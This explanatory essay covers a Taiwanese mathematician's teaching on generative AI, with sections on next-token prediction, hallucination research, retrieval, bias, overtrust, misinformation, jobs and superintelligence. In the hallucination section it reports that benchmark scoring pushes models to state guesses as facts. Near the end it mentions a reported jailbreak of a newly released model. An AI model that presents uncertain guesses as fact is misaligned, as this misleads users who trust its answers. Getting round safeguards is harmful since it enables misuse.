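# Tsai Yen-lung on the limits and risks of ChatGPT and generative AI

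## Who Tsai Yen-lung is and how he explains generative AI

Tsai Yen-lung (蔡炎龍) is a mathematician at National Chengchi University in Taipei who teaches generative AI, software that learns patterns from examples and produces new text, images or other content. Much of his public work since 2023 concerns ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and language models, the kind of program behind it. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Tsai has explained these models to mathematicians, university teachers and, through an online course with room for 2,500 people, students at universities across Taiwan.

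National Chengchi University lists Tsai Yen-lung as an associate professor whose research fields are algebraic geometry and tropical geometry, both branches of pure mathematics, as well as neural networks, deep learning and artificial intelligence. He ran the university's e-learning section in 2011 and 2012, chaired his department from 2012 to 2013, and was dean of student affairs from August 2022 to July 2025. ChatGPT appeared a few months into his term as dean. The university gave him five Teaching Excellence Awards between 2010 and 2020 and another prize for outstanding teaching in 2024.

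Tsai has put teaching material from before ChatGPT online. In *深度學習入門* ("Introduction to Deep Learning"), a deck of more than 300 slides, Tsai (2020) introduces himself as a doctor of mathematics from the University of California, Irvine, a lecturer at the Taiwan AI Academy, and the maker of online courses on deep learning and the programming language Python. He also lists two books, a co-written introduction to artificial intelligence and a Python primer, *少年Py的大冒險* ("The Great Adventure of Young Py"; Tsai, 季佳琪 and 陳先灝, 2020). The primer works through 50 practical applications in the form of a hero's journey, from the basics of the language to data analysis and then machine learning. According to its abstract, Python lets programmers spend their time on the problem rather than the language.

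His lectures on ChatGPT drew on this material. Asia University reported in *亞大邀請政大學務長蔡炎龍* ("Asia University Invites Dean Tsai Yen-lung") that more than 200 people attended one of them in person or online. His own university's teaching centre hosts his video *生成式AI的原理和教學上的應用* ("The Principles of Generative AI and Its Use in Teaching"). On 14 March 2023, he gave a more technical, hour-long talk to the applied mathematics department of National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University. The department's notice, *Generative AI* (2023), includes an abstract in English.

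The first half of that talk was about text. It began with recurrent neural networks, which read a text one piece at a time and carry a running summary forward, and moved on to transformers, a later design that relates the pieces of a text to one another directly. From there Tsai planned to reach the GPT series and ChatGPT. The second half covered four ways of making images:

- An autoencoder squeezes an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from the list.
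- A variational autoencoder also makes those lists follow a known probability distribution, so that a freshly drawn list yields a new image.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) sets two networks against each other, one producing images and one trying to tell them from real ones.
- A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

The abstract lists each model's strengths and weaknesses as a topic but gives no examples. The session had only an hour for seven or eight families of models, so it was presumably a survey.

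### The shared course

Since 2025, Tsai has explained generative AI mainly through a three-credit course, "Generative AI: Text and Image Synthesis Principles and Practice". It is one of the AI courses that an alliance of Taiwanese universities shares with a subsidy from the Ministry of Education. Tsai lectures live online on Tuesdays from four to seven. Each partner university runs its own class, with a local teacher who finds the assistants and does the grading.

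National Chengchi University's syllabus *生成式 AI* set the class size for spring 2025 at about 2,000 students, with 500 places for its own students. The revised *生成式AI* (2025) raised the total to 2,500 for the autumn and kept the 500 places. These figures are ceilings and don't measure attendance. The partner classes with known numbers are small. National Central University's *生成式AI* page shows 37 students in spring 2025, and Tunghai University's *生成式AI* listing shows 38 that autumn. National Taipei University's (NTPU) *生成式AI* outline names a local teacher for spring 2025 but gives no headcount. The total across the alliance is unclear.

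The course ran from 18 February to 3 June 2025, and the university scheduled it again from 2 September to 16 December. Tunghai University's autumn 2026 listing for the course again named Tsai as the lead teacher and showed 50 students. It is uncertain whether he also taught it in spring 2026.

The autumn 2025 plan starts with neural networks and a first exercise in recognising handwritten digits. Weeks four and five cover language models and the mathematics of transformers. The title of week four translates roughly as "large language models turn out to be this simple". Students then build a chatbot and a system for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. After a week on AI agents, the course moves on to images and ends with an online conference of student projects.

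Parts of the plan show how fast the field changed. In his 2020 slides, Tsai quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2016 had called adversarial training the most important recent development in deep learning. By 2025, the week on GANs had "once all the rage" in its title and partly covered why they were no longer the mainstream method. Week 15 covers a newer shift, in which token-predicting models have started to generate images and diffusion models have started to generate text.

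The third of the four stated aims is to explore the social and ethical challenges of generative AI and to propose technical and practical solutions. Across both terms' plans, only the description of week six mentions ethics, and that week also covers the well-known models and their common uses. The plan does not specify which ethical issues are taught, so it is evidence that Tsai teaches the subject but very weak evidence of what he thinks about it.

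Homework counts for 75% of the grade, and the syllabus encourages students to use language models for it. But work that a single prompt could have produced earns at most 3 points out of 10, and handing in the output of such a prompt unchanged counts as plagiarism.

### From a function to the next word

In the 2020 slides, Tsai starts by claiming that modern AI basically just predicts. He then gives a six-step recipe: ask a question, turn it into a function, prepare training data, build a "function-learning machine" (函數學習機), train it, and predict. A function here is meant in the mathematical sense, as a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. The machine is a neural network, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, or parameters. Each choice of parameters, written θ, determines one function f_θ.

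Training looks for parameters that make the function's outputs close to the right answers. Tsai measures the gap with a standard loss function, where x_i is an input from the training data and y_i its correct output:

L(θ) = ½ Σ ‖y_i − f_θ(x_i)‖²

Training reduces the loss by computing its slope with respect to each parameter and moving that parameter slightly downhill. Tsai's toy example has three parameters and the loss (b₁ + 2w₁ − w₂ − 3)², starting from w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b₁ = 2. With w₂ and b₁ held fixed, the loss is 4w₁², which has a slope of 8 at the starting point. A step size of 0.1 (a figure added here for illustration) lowers w₁ from 1 to 0.2 and the loss from 4 to 0.16. Real training adjusts all the parameters together and repeats this many times.

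Tsai spends most of his teaching effort on the second step, turning the question into a function, because a plausible idea can fail there without anyone noticing. For example, a function from dates to closing prices would predict a share price poorly because, as he points out, a date carries far too little information. His chatbot example tries to use a function that turns each character of a sentence into the next one. In 今天天氣很好 ("The weather is very good today"), the first 天 must give 天, and the second 天 must give 氣. One input would need two outputs, so Tsai notes on the slide that this is not a function.

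His remedy in 2020 was the recurrent network. At each step, the network's recurrent layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, which becomes part of the next step's input. The second 天 therefore comes with a different hidden state from the first, so the network can give a different output for it without contradiction. Tsai also explains that these networks are hard to train, because the error has to pass back through every step as a product of many factors, and that product often shrinks to zero before it reaches the beginning of the text. Two refined designs, LSTM and GRU, eased the problem. His sample output, from a network imitating Shakespeare, has speakers and speeches like a play but makes no sense.

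The slides also cover the other half of the mechanism, using an image example. To classify a photograph, a network gives it raw scores of 1.9 for a Formosan black bear, 1.1 for a pig and 0.2 for a python. An operation called softmax then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three, which converts the scores to 61%, 28% and 11%.

Those explanations are Tsai's, but the rest of the account is standard. The clearest parallel comes from Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅), another Taiwanese lecturer, who describes a language model as playing a game of word chains in *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理* ("Understand the Principles of Generative AI in One Lesson"). The program first cuts the text into tokens, each a word, a character or a piece of a word. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at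 random according to those probabilities. It adds this token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end.

In Lee's example, the text so far is 人工 ("artificial"). The next token has a 50% probability of being 智, which leads to "artificial intelligence", and a 20% probability of being 呼, which leads to "artificial respiration". Because the token is drawn at random, the same question can get differently worded answers. A model asked for Taiwan's highest mountain may answer "Yushan" or "The answer is Yushan". An answer about sandwiches is possible in principle but too improbable to worry about.

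In symbols, the probability of a whole text of n tokens is

p(x₁, …, x_n) = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where the product runs over t from 1 to n, and each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. This also disposes of the trouble with Tsai's weather sentence. If each character is one token, the fourth factor is the probability of 氣 after 今天天, and the input is the whole of the preceding text instead of a lone 天. The output has changed too. It is a list of probabilities, as it has to be, since a remark about today's weather can continue in more than one way.

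Most systems add one adjustable number to softmax, the temperature T. If z_i is the score of candidate i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

(On Tsai's softmax slide, T instead stands for the sum of the exponentials.) Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives the middle row of this table.

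| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token, and raising it spreads the probability out. As the temperature nears zero, the model approaches always picking the highest-scoring token, which Suzuki and Wang, in *Probabilistic Language Models and Sampling*, treat as the basic alternative to random sampling. A low temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable but doesn't make them true, because no step in this loop checks a token against the facts.

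## Errors, bias and overtrust

Tsai's best-documented advice on ChatGPT is to ask it good questions. He gave it in an online lecture on the chatbot's principles and classroom uses, at the invitation of Asia University's president, 蔡進發. According to the university, he called "asking good questions" (問好問題) the most important thing in the AI era, and said that giving the right instructions is key and that ChatGPT only does useful work when people ask it the right questions. The university's summary doesn't date the lecture, but it must have taken place between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2024, when the repository last updated its record.

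His lecture for National Chengchi University is harder to use as evidence. The video on the teaching centre's page has no date or transcript, only a link to further questions with expert replies. Neither institution's page quotes Tsai on false answers, bias or overtrust (relying on a model's answer more than its accuracy warrants), and no dated written statement by him on these subjects has been found. The spoken record is much larger. The shared course's outline points to recordings of the whole spring 2025 term on the YouTube channel Iveai and to a full set of slides. His advice to ask good questions can still be tested against other people's findings on how these models fail.

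### Why a likely answer can be false

When the three candidate tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0 and the true answer is the token with score 1, the model picks a wrong token about 76% of the time at T = 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that error rate to about 88%. If the top-scoring token were the true answer, the same change would cut the error rate from 33% to 13%.

A lower temperature also makes the errors more consistent. If someone asks the model the question in five separate conversations, the chance of getting the same false top answer all five times is about 13% at T = 1 and about 49% at T = 0.5. People who repeat a question as a check would therefore find the less random model more convincing, although it is wrong more often.

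Why would a false token get the highest score in the first place? Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an answer in two parts. (A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources.) The first part concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. They compare writing a true statement with an easier-looking task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones when half are valid and half are random errors. Any model that writes text also gives a way to sort it: accept the statements to which the model assigns a high probability, and reject the rest. If the model rarely wrote falsehoods, this sorting would work well. So where sorting is hard, the model must write falsehoods, and roughly

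error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

with some correction terms that are usually small.

Sorting is hard when the facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from many examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues look at the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, a statistical idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear just once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. This assumes that the model answers instead of declining and that its probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its data.

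The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are in effect tuning them to state guesses as facts when they are uncertain.

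Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to charge t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and "I don't know" is the better answer.

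In a post about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one correct answer each. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini ranks slightly ahead of the newer model. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model −4. The newer model made far fewer false statements, mostly because it answered fewer questions, and it was still wrong more than half the time when it did answer. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because earlier models tended to get them wrong, and both models are now more than a year old, so these aren't everyday error rates.

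Researchers disagree to some extent about how far hallucinations can be reduced. Lin's *AI hallucinations remain challenge despite advances in LLM, says NTU professor* reports the view of Yun-Nung Chen, a computer scientist at National Taiwan University, that eliminating them altogether remains difficult because the models work by predicting probable tokens. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But such a program would be of little use to most people, and Chen also describes a trade-off between breadth and precision, so the two positions are close. A search engine asked whether AI will replace humans returns links, while a chatbot composes an answer that may not appear anywhere in its training text. Lin also cites OpenAI's own figure for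 GPT-5, whose thinking mode made about six times fewer such errors than its predecessor, o3. A change that large between two generations of models means that next-token prediction alone doesn't determine the error rate.

### What a good question can fix

The core of Tsai's advice is sound because the prompt is part of the text that comes before the answer, so changing it changes every probability that follows. A vague request, like the date in his share-price example, contains too little information to determine a useful reply. If a teacher asks for "a quiz on fractions", the model has to fill in the pupils' age, the length and the difficulty. The teacher can specify these in one more sentence and avoid answers that get them wrong.

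Hung-yi Lee gave similar advice in a radio interview soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. In the Taiwan FactCheck Center's account of it, *只要掌握指令,就能掌舵AI?* ("Can You Steer AI Just by Mastering Prompts?"), he compares ChatGPT to a personal assistant that can't yet pick up unspoken hints, so users have to state precisely what they need. But he also describes a limit to this advice that the summary of Tsai's lecture doesn't mention. Specialised questions, and above all fact-checking, were very difficult for ChatGPT because it wasn't a search engine and didn't look anything up. Many chatbots now do search the web, so that reason is weaker than it was. Lee also mentioned experiments abroad that went beyond careful wording of a single question. Two copies of ChatGPT questioned each other and arrived at more accurate answers.

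The wording of a prompt can affect an answer's accuracy as well as its usefulness. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reported that models are significantly more likely to hallucinate when a user opens a claim with "my teacher said". The finding comes from Phare, a benchmark made by the AI-testing company Giskard. In Giskard's results, models were up to 15% worse at correcting false claims when the user sounded confident or cited an authority than when the user wrote something like "I've heard that". Telling a model to be brief lowered its resistance to hallucination by up to 20%, probably because correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it.

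These findings partly support Tsai, since a neutral question that leaves room for a correction is better. They also expose a weakness in the advice, because people need to know something about a subject to ask about it well. Those who have a fact wrong don't realize it, and they will write it into the question with the confidence that makes a correction less likely.

A prompt also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Instructing the model to decline when its confidence is low is worthwhile, but it only helps if that confidence tracks the model's accuracy.

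Better prompts don't remove the need to check answers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and that a better prompt halves this to 5. A specialist who works without the better prompt but catches 80% of the errors ends up believing 2 false answers, while a beginner who works with it but catches none believes 5. The better prompt helps the beginner more than it would help the specialist, but the beginner still believes more false answers.

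References are a useful test case because even a clear request for them can return invented ones. In November 2023, 陳芷洛 of National Taiwan University Library taught a class called *ChatGPT 說的可信嗎？* ("Can You Believe What ChatGPT Says?") on telling real references from false ones and verifying them. In her slides, she describes ChatGPT as talking nonsense with a straight face and knowing little of events after 2021. She also states that it doesn't reason or search the web, which is no longer true of current systems. Anyone can still check whether a work exists by looking up its title in a library catalogue. Checking whether it supports the claim is harder and often takes someone who knows the field.

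According to the outline of Tsai's shared course, local teachers at partner universities do not need to know Python or generative AI well already, because they have the recordings and slides to work from. This seems a sensible way to spread a course quickly, and the plan calls for one assistant per 30 students. But some of the people grading the students' chatbots may not know enough to notice when a chatbot is wrong.

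### Giving the model the documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), one of the topics of the course, can supply facts that the model lacks. A Coursera course on BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, presents the method specifically as a way to mitigate hallucinations. A typical system works like this:

1. The program cuts the documents into passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
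3. The same model turns the user's question into such a list.
4. The program compares the question with every passage and keeps the closest few.
5. It puts those passages into the prompt together with the question, and the language model writes the answer.

A common measure of closeness in the fourth step is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, q for the question and d for the passage:

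similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a student asks for the deadline to drop a course, and the question is represented as (0.8, 0.6). Last year's notice is (0.6, 0.8), this year's is (1, 0), and the canteen menu is (−0.6, 0.8). Their similarities to the question are 0.96, 0.80 and 0. A program that keeps only the closest passage correctly discards the menu, but it gives the model last year's notice. The model then repeats the old deadline from that notice. The similarity formula does not measure whether a passage is true or up to date.

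Even with the right passage in the prompt, the model still generates its answer by predicting the next token, and it can misread the passage or mix it with what it learned in training. If retrieval finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time with the passage and 20% of the time without it, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5%. One answer in eight is then wrong, even though retrieval and answering from the right passage both usually succeed.

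Measured rates have been worse than that in at least one demanding field, law. Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which answer from large databases of real law. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did without such a database. The count includes answers that cited a real source which didn't support the claim. These errors are probably the most dangerous for a hurried reader, because the link works and the case exists. The tests date from 2024, so today's products may well do better.

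### Bias

A model's output can also be skewed without being false. Training pushes a model to match the frequencies in its data. Pineapple is 鳳梨 in Taiwan and usually 菠蘿 in mainland China. If 80% of the relevant training text used the mainland word and 20% the Taiwanese one, a well-trained model with no other clues would reproduce that split at T = 1. A lower temperature makes the split more lopsided. Dividing all scores by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so at T = 0.5 the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the mainland word appears 94% of the time. Converting the output to traditional characters doesn't help, because 菠蘿 is still the wrong word for a reader in Taipei.

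Lyu, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, tested whether this happens. They gave 11 language models descriptions of things that have different names in Taiwan and mainland China and asked the models to name them. Most models disproportionately gave the mainland term, as one would expect if simplified Chinese dominates the training text.

Their other experiment complicates that explanation. The models had to choose whom to hire from a list of names, some typical of Taiwan and in traditional characters, others typical of the mainland and in simplified characters. Most of the models favoured the Taiwanese names, whereas a simple majority effect would have favoured the mainland ones. Lyu and colleagues suggest that preferences for particular characters, and the way models split the two scripts into tokens, may play a part. So knowing how the data is skewed isn't enough to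 predict how a given decision will be biased, and each use needs its own test.

Developers also add rules and further training to suppress offensive or slanted output. Ethan Tu (杜奕瑾), the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, described a side effect in an interview from ChatGPT's first months, which the Taiwan FactCheck Center published as *ChatGPT恐成最大假訊息製造源?* ("Could ChatGPT Become the Biggest Source of False Information?"). Tu had worked at Microsoft on a similar chatbot, Tay, which the company pulled in less than a day, after it picked up violent prejudice and racism. Tay's faults were obvious. Tu argued that a model that has learned to be polite gives correct answers more often, but its wrong or biased answers are harder to notice because they have already got past the rules.

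### Overtrust

The generative AI guidelines of Tsai's university, National Chengchi University, leave it to users to verify whether the output is true (second edition, July 2023). The guidelines aren't evidence of Tsai's own view.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, who answered puzzles where a wrong answer springs to mind first. In the classic one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

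Participants consulted the assistant on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no assistant, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

Only part of this is overtrust, because it is reasonable to rely on a tool that is usually right. If the 25-point gain from correct replies and the 15-point loss from wrong ones held at any error rate, the assistant would help on balance as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625). The overtrust is in the 15-point loss, where people gave up answers they would have got right alone. These puzzles need only a little arithmetic, so most participants could have checked the reply, and lack of knowledge can't be the only reason that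 errors get through.

Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their results in the third experiment, but the faulty assistant still lowered their accuracy. This result is relevant to the remedies Chen proposes in Lin's report, which are letting users choose between a broader and a more precise answer, having the system express its uncertainty, adding sources, and encouraging people to verify. A statement of uncertainty reaches even users who would never have checked the answer, while a source helps only those who open it, and they must still judge whether it supports the answer.

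## Misinformation, jobs and superintelligence

Tsai Yen-lung has no known public statements on AI-made misinformation, job losses, superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks) or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). There is therefore no basis for saying how, or whether, he would rank these dangers.

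Two other people named Tsai have discussed these topics in Taiwanese media, and their remarks could easily be misattributed to Tsai Yen-lung. Tsai Tsung-han (蔡宗翰), a computer scientist, said in a 2023 radio interview that people lose out to others who use AI better than they do, not to AI itself. Tsai Ming-shun (蔡明順), an executive of the Taiwan AI Academy, where Tsai Yen-lung has also lectured, said that strong AI was still rather distant.

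### Misinformation

Kung Ling-chieh (孔令傑), who teaches information management at National Taiwan University, discussed all of these dangers in a radio interview in spring 2023. An open letter prompted the interview. Signed by Elon Musk and more than a thousand others, it asked developers to pause work for six months on systems more advanced than GPT-4. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's article on the interview, Kung considers misinformation the more urgent problem, but that comparison is the article's wording. In the full transcript, updated on 5 May 2023, he calls misinformation an immediate matter that may need legislation, and says separately that he doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity within a few years. The article's ranking by urgency is a fair reading of these remarks, but Kung didn't compare how bad the two outcomes would be.

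His main point was that fake reviews now cost less to produce. A film company that wanted them once had to pay students to write them. Now, he said, an ordinary university programming class can teach students to connect a program to ChatGPT and post the results automatically. The interface he meant, OpenAI's API, is a common teaching tool and appears in the outline of Tsai's course. The program Kung imagined posts five to fifteen times a day, only during working hours. For every eight bad reviews, it adds two good ones and one irrelevant one so that the mix looks natural.

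Suppose a forum has 200 genuine reviews of a film, 120 of them good and 80 bad. In 30 days, a program that posts 11 reviews a day in Kung's proportions adds 240 bad reviews, 60 good ones and 30 irrelevant ones. The share of good reviews among those with an opinion falls from 60% to 36%, although no real viewer has changed their mind. Anyone who measures public opinion by collecting posts, as researchers had done for about a decade, would wrongly conclude that most viewers disliked the film.

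Kung thought that people might stop believing anonymous forums. He advised trusting named sources and official websites. He said that a message quoting a famous doctor on the dangers of eating spinach with eggs is almost certainly false if it has no link to the doctor's own page or a news site. The advice takes little effort to follow and doesn't require anyone to recognise AI writing, but honest people who have good reasons to post anonymously would also lose their audience.

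The fakes were already hard to recognise in 2023. At a fact-checking workshop in Taipei that July, Tsai Tsung-han showed an AI picture he had made of a protest outside the city hall, and the audience disagreed about whether it was real. 馬 (2023), in *【2023調查報導與事實查核工作坊】AI時代的真假挑戰* ("True and False in the Age of AI"), reports that the speakers, including Kung, saw no single solution and told people to learn about AI and check where a message came from.

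Ethan Tu of Taiwan AI Labs expected an arms race in which AI fights AI. In his 2023 interview, he reasoned that a program that recognises fraud as well as a person does can also help generate new fraud that evades detection. He also warned that safety rules make the remaining errors harder to notice. This could spread misinformation, because people are more likely to pass on a false answer that sounds polite and cites sources. Tu wanted algorithms that outsiders can trace, explain, verify and audit. He also proposed federated learning, in which a model learns from data that never leaves its owner's device. This protects privacy, but it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing a fake article.

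Misinformation is also a military concern in Taiwan. 曾 (2025), writing in an army communications journal, describes ChatGPT-written news as a tool of cognitive warfare, the attempt to weaken an opponent by influencing what its people believe. Such news can imitate the tone of professional reporting, and many similar posts can create a false impression of agreement. 曾 recommends an independent regulator, detection tools, media education and stronger laws.

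### Jobs

Kung was less worried about jobs. Asked whether people should automate even jobs they find fulfilling, he said yes, and compared those jobs to driving a horse-drawn carriage. The coachman who lost his living to the car deserved sympathy, he said, but the car was still worth having. He enjoys finding mistakes in his own students' English and is good at it, but he would hand over 80 or 90% of that work to a good tool.

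He expected routine junior jobs to shrink, especially those in which people take instructions and rarely talk to anyone. Examples were programmers who write code to a specification and junior lawyers who look up statutes and draft pleadings. A law firm that let AI do its juniors' work might one day run out of senior lawyers, who all start as juniors. Kung thought far-sighted firms would keep hiring juniors to train them.

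This may be too hopeful, because trained lawyers can leave. Suppose (the figures are invented) that training a junior costs a firm NT$500,000 more than using AI, and that the trained lawyer is later worth NT$800,000 to whichever firm employs them. If half of the trained lawyers move to competitors, the firm gets back an average of NT$400,000 and loses NT$100,000 per junior. It stops hiring juniors, even though the profession as a whole would have gained NT$300,000 from each. To solve this, even firms with foresight would have to share the cost, or the state would have to pay part of it.

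Tu compared generative tools to Google, which made people who could use it far more capable than people who couldn't. He expected demand for workers who know how to direct an AI, including some who can't draw or program. His argument addresses which workers gain an advantage, but not how many of them employers will need.

Lin Yi-jing (林宜敬), Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, is gloomier. In his slides of 23 January 2026, *人工智慧對學術界之衝擊* ("The Impact of AI on Academia"), he predicts a large effect on the global job market. According to Lin, people were safer in earlier technological revolutions the younger they were and the closer they were to a computer or a classroom. He asks whether AI reverses all three patterns, so that these people are now in the most danger. On another slide, he states that the AI revolution replaces white-collar office workers.

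Lin and Kung largely agree about who is exposed, but unlike Lin, Kung expects each new technology to create new tasks. A different Lin, the National Taiwan University computer scientist Shou-De Lin, describes a more gradual process in *AI Is Reshaping Human Value*. He writes that mental work is being broken into tasks, some of which people are already handing over to AI. A job can survive the loss of several tasks, but an employer may then need fewer people to do it.

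劉善雅 (2025), a co-director of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's bioethics centre, writes in a newspaper column that calculators didn't put accountants out of work and cleaning robots haven't replaced all cleaners, but that AI has already triggered large layoffs in quite a few occupations in the United States. The column gives no figures for these layoffs, so they are weak evidence of how far job losses will go.

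None of these Taiwanese speakers gives employment figures for Taiwan. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister, believes that changes in education, the labour ministry's retraining programmes and a strong safety net have reduced Taiwanese fears of being replaced. Even if people are less afraid, the risk could still be growing.

### Superintelligence

Kung didn't expect extinction soon, partly because AI had a good brain but no hands or feet. He said a self-driving car could kill a person but not destroy the world, and that nobody with nuclear weapons would be foolish enough to connect the launch button to a program with random outputs. He also saw ChatGPT as at most a step from weak AI, which does one specific task, towards strong AI, which can handle anything, and he thought there was still a long way to go. He thought AI could quite possibly become smarter than people in many respects, but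 this didn't trouble him much because, he argued, nobody resents Excel for making tables faster.

The point about hands and feet is less convincing now, because AI agents can carry out long tasks on computers and an attack on a bank or a power grid doesn't need a body. A Taiwanese blog post of 12 June 2026, *科技青春期* ("The Adolescence of Technology"), gives the example of Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Mythos could find previously unknown security holes in important systems, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a few institutions for defensive testing.

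In his slides, Lin Yi-jing calls AI "a huge threat to humanity" and says nobody can stop its development. He puts the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton next to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work to build the first atomic bomb, and cites Oppenheimer's remark that people go ahead when something is "technically sweet". His example of AI's power is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It predicted 200 million shapes in a year, when working out just one used to take a doctoral thesis.

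It is less clear what Lin fears most. The slides mention neither extinction nor superintelligence. Several concern political power, with claims that whoever controls AI will control the future, that AI believes what its trainers feed it, and that the United States, Taiwan and the European Union might together build a "democratic AI". The deck has no transcript, so there is little basis for counting him among those who put extinction first.

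One argument for dealing with near-term harms first is that money, attention and legislative time are limited. Fake posts and job losses are already happening, so a government can measure them, try a remedy and see whether it works. On this view, superintelligence is distant, and rules written for it today may not fit what eventually appears. In the same 2025 column, 劉善雅 took a similar position in response to a public statement in which more than 850 people called for a halt to work on superintelligence. 劉善雅 favours using AI to improve health and relationships over worrying that it will rule humans, but the column also includes the opposing worry that AI's abilities may outpace the safeguards.

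Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter*, compares the arrival of an intelligence that could marginalise humanity to a future asteroid strike, which is worth taking seriously long before the impact. The comparison works because preparation takes time. For illustration, suppose a danger is forecast to be 15 years away and preparing for it takes 10. A government can wait 5 years if the forecast is right, but if the danger is really 7.5 years away, the government is already 2.5 years late. Postponing the work until the danger is visible therefore relies on the forecast being right, and Shou-De Lin notes that generative AI has advanced faster than many people expected.

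The blog post introduces an essay on the risks of powerful AI by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and compares him to a man who shouts that hammers are dangerous while selling the most expensive ones. The blogger still finds the worry more real because it comes from the head of a leading lab. But Amodei's position is weak evidence for or against his warning, because he knows the technology well and also profits from its reputation for power.

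According to the blog post, Anthropic released the model Fable 5, a version with stronger defences. Within three days of the launch, people found that it might be open to jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards, and the US government demanded the model's withdrawal.

Anthropic tried to make the model safer before releasing it, but a weakness still became known within days. The case involves people misusing an AI, not an AI escaping human control, so it doesn't show that superintelligence is near. Such misuse is already a harm, so people who put near-term harms first also have a reason to care about safeguards. If safeguards are this hard to get right for a current model, it makes sense to start the slow work on them now, alongside the work on misinformation and jobs. Tu's demand for algorithms that outsiders can audit would help with both efforts.

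Kung and Lin both doubt that anyone will stop developing AI. Kung compared technological development to an arms race, in which a company that pauses for six months falls behind. He didn't believe that even Musk's own company, Tesla, would pause. He thought that research would continue but that governments could decide which products reach the public. The American demand to withdraw Fable 5 was a decision of that kind. Kung also compared AI research to a virus laboratory, which has to keep its samples from escaping. Control over products can't prevent such an escape, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.
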